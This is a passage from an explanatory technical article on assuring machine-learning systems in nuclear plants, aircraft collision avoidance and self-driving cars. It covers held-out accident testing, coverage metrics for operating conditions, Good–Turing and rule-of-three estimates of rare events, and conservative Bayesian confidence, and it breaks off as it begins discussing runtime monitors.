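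Even the 99% is probably optimistic. OpenMax has a setting that controls how it treats extreme distances, and the published figures use the value that gave the highest mean accuracy, including accuracy on the withheld accident. In a real plant, nobody could tune the setting on an accident that hasn't happened yet. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the value by treating one of the known accidents as unknown, which is sensible but assumes that the next unexpected accident will resemble the one used for tuning.

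A larger experiment showed the same weakness. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) presents SCOPE, a method that measures how far a new event lies from stored training examples. SCOPE was trained on four families of accident from a public set of simulations, then tested on whether it would reject five other families that had enough runs to give a meaningful rejection rate. It rejected nearly all runs from four of the five: rod withdrawal, rod insertion, load rejection (a sudden loss of electrical demand) and a break in the letdown line, which drains coolant from the reactor circuit.

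It detected only 8.8% of the runs in the fifth family, moderator dilution. In this accident, the concentration of neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant slowly falls and the nuclear reaction gradually speeds up, so each stretch of data looks close to something familiar. The 8.8% is an average over five repetitions of the training with different random starting values, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. Since a detection rate cannot be negative, these figures imply that one repetition detected about 44% of the runs and the other four detected almost none.

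In a separate test, SCOPE trained on three of its four known families and had to reject the fourth. The table shows these results alongside those of the Korean study. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues counted five-minute windows of data and SCOPE counted whole runs.

| Withheld accident | Rejected as unknown, Kim and colleagues | Rejected as unknown, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
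| Coolant leak | 100% | about 100% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 100% | about 100% |
| Main steam pipe break | 38–99%, depending on the network | 36% |
| Feedwater pipe break | not tested | about 100% |

Steam-pipe breaks were the hardest in both studies. The SCOPE paper attributes this to the temperature and flow patterns they share with the remaining known accidents, particularly tube ruptures. An untrained accident is therefore most likely to go unnoticed when it resembles a trained one, which is also when the wrong diagnosis looks most plausible to an operator.

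All these results come from simulators. They show whether a model detects accident types missing from its training data, but not whether it would do so with readings from real instruments. Simulator errors could make a familiar accident in the plant look unknown, or hide the difference between a new accident and a familiar one.

### Holding out whole event types

Many evaluations don't include a new type of event. Ayodeji and Liu (2019), in *Recurrent neural network based decision support system*, simulated normal operation and five faults, and split the 5,446 time steps into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also tested the model on an unlabelled 40% rupture in a steam generator, for which the training data already contained 30% and 60% ruptures. This is a useful test of whether the model can estimate a size between two known ones, but it doesn't show how the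 model would handle a different kind of fault.

A stricter test could proceed as follows.

1. Group the events by mechanism before training. Near twins belong in the same group, as in the SCOPE experiment, which combined leaks in the hot and cold pipes of the reactor circuit. For a car, a child in a box and a child under a blanket might form one group.
2. Remove one group completely, including from the data used to choose settings and thresholds. Train the model, test it on the missing group, and repeat this for every group. To choose the settings, treat one of the remaining groups as unknown.
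3. Divide the remaining data by whole simulation runs or recordings. Never put different parts of the same run into training and testing.
4. Count how often the system answers "don't know" or takes a safe action for the missing group. With the same settings, count its false alarms on familiar events, since a model that always answers "don't know" would catch everything.
5. Repeat the test on real recordings from places and days that did not contribute to training. Where no recordings of an accident exist, use test rigs and the milder disturbances that plants do record.
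6. Report the number of runs and the result for every group, along with the mean and the worst result. A group with only one run cannot support a percentage.

The usual random split can hide memorisation, as an invented example shows. A laboratory simulates five types of accident with 40 runs each and cuts every run into 30 overlapping windows, which gives 6,000 windows. It randomly assigns 80% of them to training and the rest to testing. Except for the first and last windows in a run, each test window has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. If windows last five minutes and start ten seconds apart, as in the Korean study, those neighbours share 97% of their data. A model could therefore do well on the test by memorising the training windows and copying the label of the nearest one.

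The laboratory then trains the model five more times, each time leaving out one type and testing the model on all 40 runs of that type.

| Accident type | Random split: windows diagnosed correctly | Type withheld: runs given "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak | 99% | 40 of 40 |
| Tube rupture | 99% | 39 of 40 |
| Rod withdrawal | 99% | 40 of 40 |
| Pump failure | 98% | 38 of 40 |
| Slow dilution | 100% | 3 of 40 |
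| **Mean** | **99%** | **80%** |
| **Worst** | **98%** | **7.5%** |

Slow dilution has the best score in the random split because the model easily recognises it once it has labelled examples. Without them, the model labels 37 of the 40 runs as some other accident. The random split could not reveal this, since every accident type in its test set was also in its training set.

The mean of 80% is misleading too. Suppose the laboratory's safety case uses it to assume a miss rate of 0.2, with a fallback that fails in 5% of the cases where it receives an alarm. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, of these events would have no successful fallback. For an unlisted event that behaves like slow dilution, the miss rate is 0.925 and the share is about 93%, nearly four times as high.

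## Measuring how much of the operating conditions the data covers

Holding out accident types shows what a model does when its training data has a gap, but developers also need to find the gaps in their data. They can do this by dividing the ODD into small regions and counting the examples in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes such a procedure for aircraft. Most of the procedure also works for the street with the parked vans.

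### From a list of conditions to a list of gaps

Developers start by listing the parameters that could affect safety. One way to find them is to work backwards from accidents, as *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does for a car that parks itself. The paper starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, traces the events that could lead to it, and identifies the measurable conditions that affect each event. For instance, detection depends on rain, fog, snow, light, sun angle and speed, and braking depends on the road surface.

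The developers then divide each parameter into ranges. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance call speeds from 31 to 60 km/h "medium", a range that would be too coarse for the street. With the braking figures from the earlier example, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 31 km/h and about 18 metres from 50 km/h. If a child appears 10 metres ahead, the car stops in time from 31 km/h but not from 50 km/h, yet a single test at 31 km/h would count the whole range as covered. Parameters that matter more for safety therefore need narrower ranges.

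A program can suggest better limits, but someone has to check them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a decision tree, which learns yes-or-no rules, to refine their limits from simulated runs. One resulting rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD in certain conditions of light, visibility and sun angle. The next rule accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if the rain is not too heavy, so the two rules can place a car at 60 km/h both outside and inside the ODD.

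Next, the developers remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. Stefani and colleagues applied their procedure to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They used 100 ranges for the difference in altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 60 for the time until the two aircraft are closest. These three parameters alone make 192,000 combinations. If the other aircraft is flying level, 1,400 feet higher, and the two will be closest in five seconds, the altitude difference can shrink by only about 270 feet, even at the study's highest vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute. The developers can therefore drop this combination. Constraints based on the aircraft's motion removed roughly 60% of the combinations.

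Dropping a combination merely because it is unlikely is riskier, and the DLR team would do so only if the certification authority agreed. Constraints that seem physically necessary can also be wrong. For example, a rule that excludes heavy rain with a dry road would miss the case of a car driving under a railway bridge.

Counting is easy for simulated scenes because the program can save the values it used to generate them. For recordings, a person or another program has to label each scene. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tested a labelling tool on 90,000 driving scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. They first trained a large vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to recognise 68 types of traffic conflict. They then trained a much smaller network to reproduce the large model's answers from data that the car's perception system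 had already computed.

The small network had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. (F1 combines the share of flagged scenes that contain the conflict with the share of conflicts that the tool finds, and 1 is perfect.) The small network took about 7 seconds per scene, while the large model took 69 seconds and a person 10 to 15 minutes. However, an automated annotator produced most of the "human" labels in the test, so the scores partly measure agreement between programs.

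Labelling errors matter most for rare events. Suppose a conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes, and a tool finds 8 of them but also flags 0.1% of the other scenes. It would report about 98 examples, and about 90 of them would be wrong. A person should therefore check the scenes included in every small count.

The count produces a list of missing combinations, which developers can enter into the simulator as settings for new scenes. They then add the resulting examples to the data and count again. Counting simulated and real examples separately makes sense, because a combination with 50 simulated examples and no real ones is covered only if the simulator is credible under those conditions.

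Stefani and colleagues stop when every remaining combination contains at least one data point from an executed scenario. They note that this is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it, since a test can pass through a region without exposing its fault. If a model fails in 20% of cases in a region, one test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. It takes 14 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so developers should set a higher minimum for dangerous regions.

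### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it contains all the required combinations of conditions. It is representative if the conditions occur in the proportions expected in operation. A data set can easily have one property without the other.

Suppose dusk, heavy rain and strong glare coincide in one of every 1,000 scenes on the road. A representative sample of 500 scenes would have a 61% chance of containing no such scene. The developers could fill this gap by adding simulated examples until half the scenes had this combination, but the data would no longer be representative.

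This matters when developers calculate a failure rate. If the model fails in 10% of the rare scenes and 0.1% of all others, its failure rate on the enriched data is about 5%, but only 0.11% on the road. Developers can correct for this by measuring the failure rate in each region and weighting it by how often the region occurs:

overall failure rate = Σ *P*(region) × failure rate in that region.

The enriched data provides enough examples to measure the failure rates, and recordings from operation provide the frequencies.

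The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both properties in its guidance for machine learning applications. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) summarise the relevant items in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Under objective DA-04, developers state their requirements for the data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin. Under item DM-07-2, they check that the data follows the prescribed distribution, for which EASA names several statistical tests. Objective DM-08 is a final check that the test data covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Objective LM-16 concerns coverage of pairs of ODD parameters.

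EASA gives no numerical threshold for the "necessary level", so developers have to propose and defend one. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of the guidance, which would extend it to reinforcement learning and to systems whose human user may be remote or absent. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports that a second proposal for separate rules is due in 2026 and will apply EASA's general AI framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

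### What full pair coverage leaves out

Covering every combination is often too expensive, so developers may settle for covering every combination of *t* values. This is *t*-way combinatorial coverage. With *n* parameters of *v* values each, the number of combinations to cover is

C(*n*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ,

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *n* parameters.

Suppose the developers describe the street with eight parameters, such as light, rain, glare and type of road user, and give each one four values. This makes 4⁸ = 65,536 full combinations. The eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 448 value pairs. They also form 56 triples, each with 64 combinations of values, for a total of 3,584 value triples.

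Each scene contains 28 value pairs, so a carefully designed set of 32 scenes can include all 448 pairs. The table compares such a set with 1,000 scenes whose values a program draws independently and with equal probability.

| Values that must occur together | Combinations to cover | Covered by 32 designed scenes | Expected coverage by 1,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 448 | 100% | 100% |
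| 3 | 3,584 | at most 50% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 17,920 | at most 12.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The developers could truthfully report 100% pair coverage with 32 scenes, which is one in every 2,048 full combinations. A child at dusk in heavy rain with strong glare is a combination of four values, and the designed set contains at most an eighth of such four-value combinations. Pair coverage is a sensible target if failures usually depend on one or two conditions. Developers can test this assumption against the failures they have already found.

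Projection coverage is a closely related measure. Picture each scene as a point in a grid with eight axes, then project all the points onto two of the axes, like shadows on a wall. The measure is the share of cells with a shadow in them, averaged or added up over all choices of axes. If one point per cell is enough, this is the same as pair coverage, but developers can also require a minimum number *w* for each cell and calculate

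coverage = Σ min(*n*, *w*) / Σ *w*,

where *n* is the number of points in a cell and both sums run over all cells. Suppose each of the 16 combinations of light and rain needs 50 scenes. If 14 have enough, one has 10 and one has none, 94% of the cells contain something, but the coverage is only 89%.

Density-based coverage, which has no fixed cells, usually relies on kernel density estimation. This scores each point in the ODD by its similarity to the examples, much as the 1995 neural network for San Onofre did. Developers choose a minimum score and calculate how much of the ODD scores above it.

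Stefani and colleagues describe experiments by Hirschle and colleagues with two simpler geometric measures. One draws the tightest convex boundary around all the data, so new examples inside the boundary don't increase the measured coverage, and holes there don't show. The other puts a sphere around each example and can give coverage above 100% because the spheres overlap. Density estimation located regions with little data better, but, as in the San Onofre network, too large a *σ* will hide a gap.

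### Checking proportions in simulated flights

The coverage-driven verification study by Stefani and colleagues shows how a data set can fill most of its ranges and still have the wrong proportions. The team examined 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of two experimental collision avoidance systems: VCAS, which tells an aircraft to climb or descend, and HCAS, which tells it to turn. These simulations were not designed to achieve coverage. The encounters began about 55 seconds before the aircraft were closest, and the aircraft carrying the system started its avoidance manoeuvre with about 30 seconds left.

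The team needed an expected distribution for each parameter to judge the proportions. It recommends basing this distribution on real recordings if possible, otherwise on representative simulations, then on a physically plausible assumption, and on expert opinion as a last resort. For this demonstration, it relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, it assumed that vertical speeds follow a bell curve because aircraft rarely climb or descend at extreme rates.

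The chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA names, turned out to be useless for so much data. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Suppose a parameter should fall into two ranges equally often, but the split is 50.5% to 49.5%. With 1,000 examples the statistic is 0.1, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With a million examples it is 100, so the test rejects the data over a difference that hardly matters.

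The team therefore used two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's *V* is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of examples, which gives 0.01 in both cases above. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where *P* is the expected share of a range, *Q* is its share in the data, and the sum runs over all ranges. Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The team proposed calling *D* below 0.15 and *V* below 0.20 good or better, and treating *D* of 0.50 or *V* of 0.40 as a failure. These are its own guidelines and not EASA limits.

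| System and parameter | Ranges filled | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: difference in altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.168 |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 | 0.236 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| HCAS: distance to other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| HCAS: bearing of other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 | 0.278 |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.556 |
| HCAS: speed of other aircraft | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
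| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Under the team's criterion, every range must contain data and both measures must be good. Four of the eight parameters pass. The altitude data covers 90% of its ranges but fails on *D*, because most of it lies within 500 feet of zero while the expected bell curve spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. This may be partly because the expected curve is too wide, since Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate near small altitude differences.

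Empty ranges strongly affect *D*. A single one would make *D* infinite, so the team replaced each zero with a share of one in a million. If the data matches expectations except that one range with an expected share of 10% is empty, *D* is about 1.06, a clear failure. With a replacement value of one in a thousand, it would be only 0.37.

The published values of *V* may not follow the stated formula. Under that formula, a *V* of 0.168 means that the share of the data in any altitude band differs from the expected share by at most 8 percentage points, which does not fit the large mismatch the paper describes. The paper's discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom (here, the number of ranges minus one), a step missing from the formula. With 100 ranges, this would make *V* about ten times smaller. If the team did this, recalculating *V* with the stated formula would make altitude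 fail on both measures and lower distance from "excellent" to "moderate". Anyone who reuses the thresholds should first check which formula they apply to.

The criterion also checks each parameter separately. The data could pass every check and still contain no encounter that combines a small altitude difference with a fast climb. Stefani and colleagues check such combinations with their completeness procedure, which they run afterwards because adding data changes the proportions.

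### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Experts may be unable to say in advance which combinations of conditions belong in an ODD, especially for an older, poorly documented system. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents autoSAFE, a tool that derives the ODD from recorded states, such as combinations of altitude, speed and time.

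1. The program sets some of the recorded states aside for calibration. It merges near-duplicates among the rest, so that a condition does not count for more because it appears a thousand times.
2. It places a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ on each remaining state. The function equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. It is wide where recorded states are close together and narrow around isolated ones.
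3. It combines all the functions into one score, *α*(*x*) = 1 − Π(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)), where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. If two recorded states contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
4. If the developers have supplied states that must lie outside the ODD, the program finds the one with the highest score and narrows the function that contributes most to it. It repeats this until all these states score below a set limit.
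5. It uses the calibration states to choose the score that counts as inside. If the developers accept wrongly excluding 10% of valid states and have 999 calibration states, the threshold is the 100th lowest score. A new state from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it.

The team tested autoSAFE on the two collision avoidance systems with known ODDs, using 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and generated a million test states for each. At the calibrated threshold, more than 99% of the states autoSAFE accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the VCAS ODD and 46% of those inside the HCAS ODD, because the simulated flights had never reached large parts of either ODD.

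This is a poor recovery of the full ODD, but it is still informative about coverage. Developers can compare the derived ODD with the one their experts wrote and, where the two differ, look for data or a reason to narrow the ODD. The real gaps are probably larger than measured, because the team deliberately placed half of the test states close to recorded ones.

The method is also good at excluding holes in the data. In another VCAS test, the team left out encounters with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to go. A convex boundary around the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of test states from this hole, while autoSAFE accepted 4.2%. Supplying step 4 with examples from the hole reduced autoSAFE's rate to 0.55%.

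The method has several weaknesses. It treats bearings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they point in almost the same direction. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepted 86% of the states outside the ODD in an artificial five-parameter problem, so the calibration in step 5 is essential. The team did not test it on mislabelled data or on conditions that change between development and operation.

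The derived ODD shows where data exists, not where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues note that it includes dangerous conditions if they occur in the recordings and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. Developers also cannot use it to prove that the same data is sufficient, because its boundary follows the data, so coverage will be high however little of the world the data contains.

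### Conditions missing from the list

The main objection to all these measures is that they only measure coverage of the parameters someone listed. Under EASA's objective DA-03, which Christensen and colleagues quote, the applicant defines those parameters, and counting the data afterwards can't show that one is missing. For example, both studies of proportions and derived ODDs fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed at zero in the VCAS simulations, so neither counts the lack of encounters with climbing or descending aircraft as a gap.

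The street example shows how much a coverage figure depends on the list of parameters. Suppose a data set contains all 65,536 combinations of the eight parameters. The developers then think of the child in the cardboard box and add a ninth parameter, the road user's covering, with the values "none", "box", "blanket" and "umbrella". If every existing scene has the value "none", coverage of full combinations falls from 100% to 25%, although the data has not changed. Pair coverage falls only to 83%, because the data still contains 480 of the 576 value pairs.

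A coverage figure can therefore support claims only about listed conditions, and only if the developers state the parameters, ranges, excluded combinations and minimum counts. A reviewer can then check a claim such as "every possible combination of light, rain, glare and road user occurs in at least 14 test scenes, including three recorded on real roads". If an accident later happens at dusk in the rain, investigators can look up whether the developers had tested that combination and whether the examples were real. Estimating how often unlisted events will occur requires other evidence.

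## Estimating how often something new will occur

Developers can use records of past unexpected events, harmful or not, to estimate how often something new of any kind will happen, even though they cannot measure the rate of a particular unlisted event in advance.

### Counting the types seen once

Suppose a fleet of cars has logged 200 surprises, and engineers have sorted them by type. Sixty are of a type that appears only once in the log. If an engineer picks one of the 200 at random, there is a 30% chance that the other 199 contain nothing of the same type. The next surprise on the road is in almost the same position relative to the 200 in the log, so the chance that it will be of a new type is also about 30%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

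*P*(next event is of a new type) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of events.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in machine learning, includes the exact version. A type with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* + 1 events with probability (*n* + 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing by *n* + 1 gives the probability, *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, that the type is absent from the first *n* events and then occurs in the next one. Summing this over all types gives the average chance that the next event is new. The simple formula uses *n* events instead of *n* + 1, which makes little difference with 200 events.

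If the fleet drove a million kilometres to collect this log, it should now meet a new type about 60 times per million kilometres, or about once every 560 hours at an average speed of 30 km/h. A safety case can use this as a rough estimate of the rate of unlisted events, although many of them will be harmless, such as meeting an unfamiliar kind of scooter.

The log must contain repeats, because if engineers delete duplicates to save storage, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%. The log must also include unusual events that the car did not flag. A car that classifies a child in a cardboard box as litter will not flag the event, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of ordinary driving.

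Most importantly, the events must come from real operation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) weights failures by how often each input occurs in operation, as in the earlier calculation by region. In a simulator, the designers choose these frequencies. Suppose a program draws 100,000 scenes from 500 equally likely types of event. Each type appears about 200 times and none appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. This is correct for the simulator, which has no new types left to produce, but it does not measure how often new types of event will occur on a real street.

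The same problem affects repeated testing. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call it the "pesticide paradox". A system that developers have debugged until it passes a simulation is free only of the bugs that simulation can find.

### What counts as a type

The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended Good–Turing to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and tested it on recordings from wearable motion sensors. One data set had 1,533 five-second recordings of 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt to the definition of a type gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of operation in types with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

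Pal and colleagues' main result is that about 95% of operation falls into types with fewer than five examples, both for a finely divided set of sensor recordings and for 275 hospital admissions. They take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use, but the evidence is weak because coarser types would have lowered either figure. They also calculated the results from each type's observed share, which is zero for a type that never appeared. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the data is spread over known types and leaves out the unseen types that Good–Turing was designed to estimate.

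A fixed list of event types causes the opposite problem. Yildiz and colleagues took their traffic conflicts from a study of human drivers that defines 95 types. A log sorted into those types can never contain a 96th, so the estimated rate of new types will eventually approach zero, however strange the events become.

For a safety case, it makes sense to count two surprises as the same type if one fix would deal with both. For example, a child in a box and a child under a blanket are one type if the car brakes for any solid object, but two if the developers have to train the model on each.

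### The rule of three

Sometimes the log contains no examples of the event that matters, such as a collision with a pedestrian. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because an event with probability *p* per trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never occurring in *n* trials, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

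*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that confidence in this sense describes the strength of the test. If the true rate were above the limit, a test this long would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

To find the exposure needed for a target rate, developers divide 3 by the target.

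| Claim | Exposure needed without an occurrence |
|---|---|
| A shutdown system fails in at most 1 of 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| A car hits a pedestrian at most once per million hours | 3 million hours |
| A car has at most 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, the US rate for human drivers in 2013 | 275 million miles |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. If the plan allows for one occurrence, the number of miles required is about 4.7 divided by the target rate, instead of 3 divided by that rate.

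In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman proposes a test 3 to 10 times as long as the target interval between mishaps. For example, a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles would take a billion miles of testing with fewer than ten mishaps. With nine mishaps, the best estimate just meets the target. For 95% confidence that the cars meet it, they could have at most four.

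The rule assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, made up of 30 nearly identical versions of each of 100 situations. If all versions of a situation pass or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. A fleet of cars with the same software has a similar weakness. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on a power cut that disables all the traffic lights, who says that if 98% of 1,000 cars handle it, 20 are in trouble at the same time.

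The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining a model changes its failure rate, so miles driven with the old version count for the new one only if the developers can justify including them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning might provide that justification by keeping the car's overall failure rate low and fairly constant while the learned parts change. Moving to another city or season can change the rate even if the software stays the same.

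### When fixing surprises hardly helps

Developers usually fix the cause of each surprise and continue testing. Koopman argues that this may barely improve safety if there are very many rare types of surprise (a heavy tail). He compares two imaginary cars that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first has 100 possible types of surprise, while the second has 100,000, with each type a thousand times rarer.

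The table shows the expected results after a billion miles, assuming every fix works. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises over that distance. The table also includes a mixed case, in which half the surprises come from 50 common types and half from 50,000 rare ones.

| Possible types | Miles between occurrences of one type | Types seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Miles between surprises after fixes |
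|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 0 | 0% | probably none left |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 990 | 99% | 1.01 million |
| 50 common and 50,000 rare | 100 million and 100 billion | 495 | 50% | 2.02 million |

If there are 100 types of surprise, the car meets each about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and the developers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, the car meets only 1% of them, so nearly 1,000 successful fixes reduce the rate of surprises by only 1%.

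In the mixed case, it is easy to expect too much from additional miles. The first billion miles halves the rate of surprises, but a second billion would only increase the distance between surprises from 2.02 to 2.04 million miles, because the common types are already gone.

Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which case they are in. It approximates the share of surprises that would remain if they completely fixed every type seen so far. For the log of 200 surprises, that share is about 30%.

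Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. The result also depends on how many types each fix covers. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, Koopman accepts that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. Suppose the 100,000 types form 1,000 groups of 100, and one fix covers a whole group. After a billion miles, 63% of the groups would have appeared, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles, then to about 20 million after three billion miles. General safeguards can therefore shorten the tail, provided that developers test each fix on members of the group that they did not use to design it.

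Fixes can also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If half the fixes failed in the case with 100 types, the distance between surprises would rise only from one million to two million miles. Koopman adds that the world keeps changing and that larger fleets meet more rare events. He expects developers will probably not solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future, so cars will still need help from people.

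### Deciding whether every scenario type has appeared

Good–Turing estimates the probability of new types. A stricter aim is to show that no types are missing. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets that each contain a random coupon until the set is complete. They analyse driving data to obtain a statistical guarantee that it covers all scenario types, and use this guarantee to decide when to stop. The guarantee does not establish whether developers have tested enough examples of each type.

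With *k* equally common types, the average number of events needed to see them all is

*k* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*).

Seeing all 100 types takes an average of 519 events, and about 760 events give a 95% chance of having seen them all. Koopman's first car would therefore have to drive an average of 519 million miles to meet every type of surprise, and his second car about 1.2 trillion miles.

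When some types are rarer than others, the rarest one largely determines how long the search takes. If it makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, developers need about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it, as in the rule of three. They therefore have to assume either how many types exist or how rare the rarest one is. Such an assumption is reasonable for a limited task, such as changing lanes on a motorway, where engineers can define scenario types by the positions and movements of nearby vehicles. It is much harder to justify for everything that might enter a town street.

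de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, take up a related question, whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. This again depends on which aspects the developers have listed.

### Combining test results with prior confidence

The rule of three leaves out everything developers know before testing, such as the results of checks on the braking system. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updating it with the test results. But few engineers can justify a complete prior for failures this rare, and arbitrary details of the prior can strongly affect the conclusion.

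Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and a lowest rate that is technically possible. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

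*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

if *p* is above *ε*. In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is barely worse than *p*, which makes it hard to expose in a test.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a goal of one-hundredth that rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to become 95% confident that its rate is no higher than the human one. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal.

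Much of the final confidence comes from the strong prior. A confidence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 95% to odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only roughly double the odds. The developers therefore need good evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulations or verification of the safety subsystems. If it comes mainly from a simulator without cardboard boxes, the prior leaves out the events that the road test is meant to reveal.

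The method can also carry evidence over to another city or software version. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, which is more than in the first city because the assessor has no direct prior confidence that the car meets the goal in the second.

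In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extended the method to components with two types of error, such as runtime monitors. They found that assessors can become overconfident when the log doesn't record the type of each failure, even if their calculations are conservative. In one example, a monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has evidence that even a good monitor makes some errors of both types, needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the type isn't recorded, the calculated number is about a thousandth of that. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor would never make this type of error, a single such error permanently reduces the conservative confidence to zero.

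Salako and Muhammad also examined doubts about independence. As failure-free decisions accumulated, confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because an unreliable monitor can also produce a very long failure-free record if easy conditions persist. Developers can reduce this doubt by testing across different routes, seasons and traffic conditions, but more hours on the same quiet road may eventually increase it.

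## Choosing what a runtime monitor watches

A fleet that encounters a new type of event every few hundred hours needs a runtime monitor, and its developers have to decide which signals the monitor should use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three types by the signals they use.

- An ODD monitor checks declared conditions, such as visibility or altitude, against their limits. It usually needs sensors besides the model's own.
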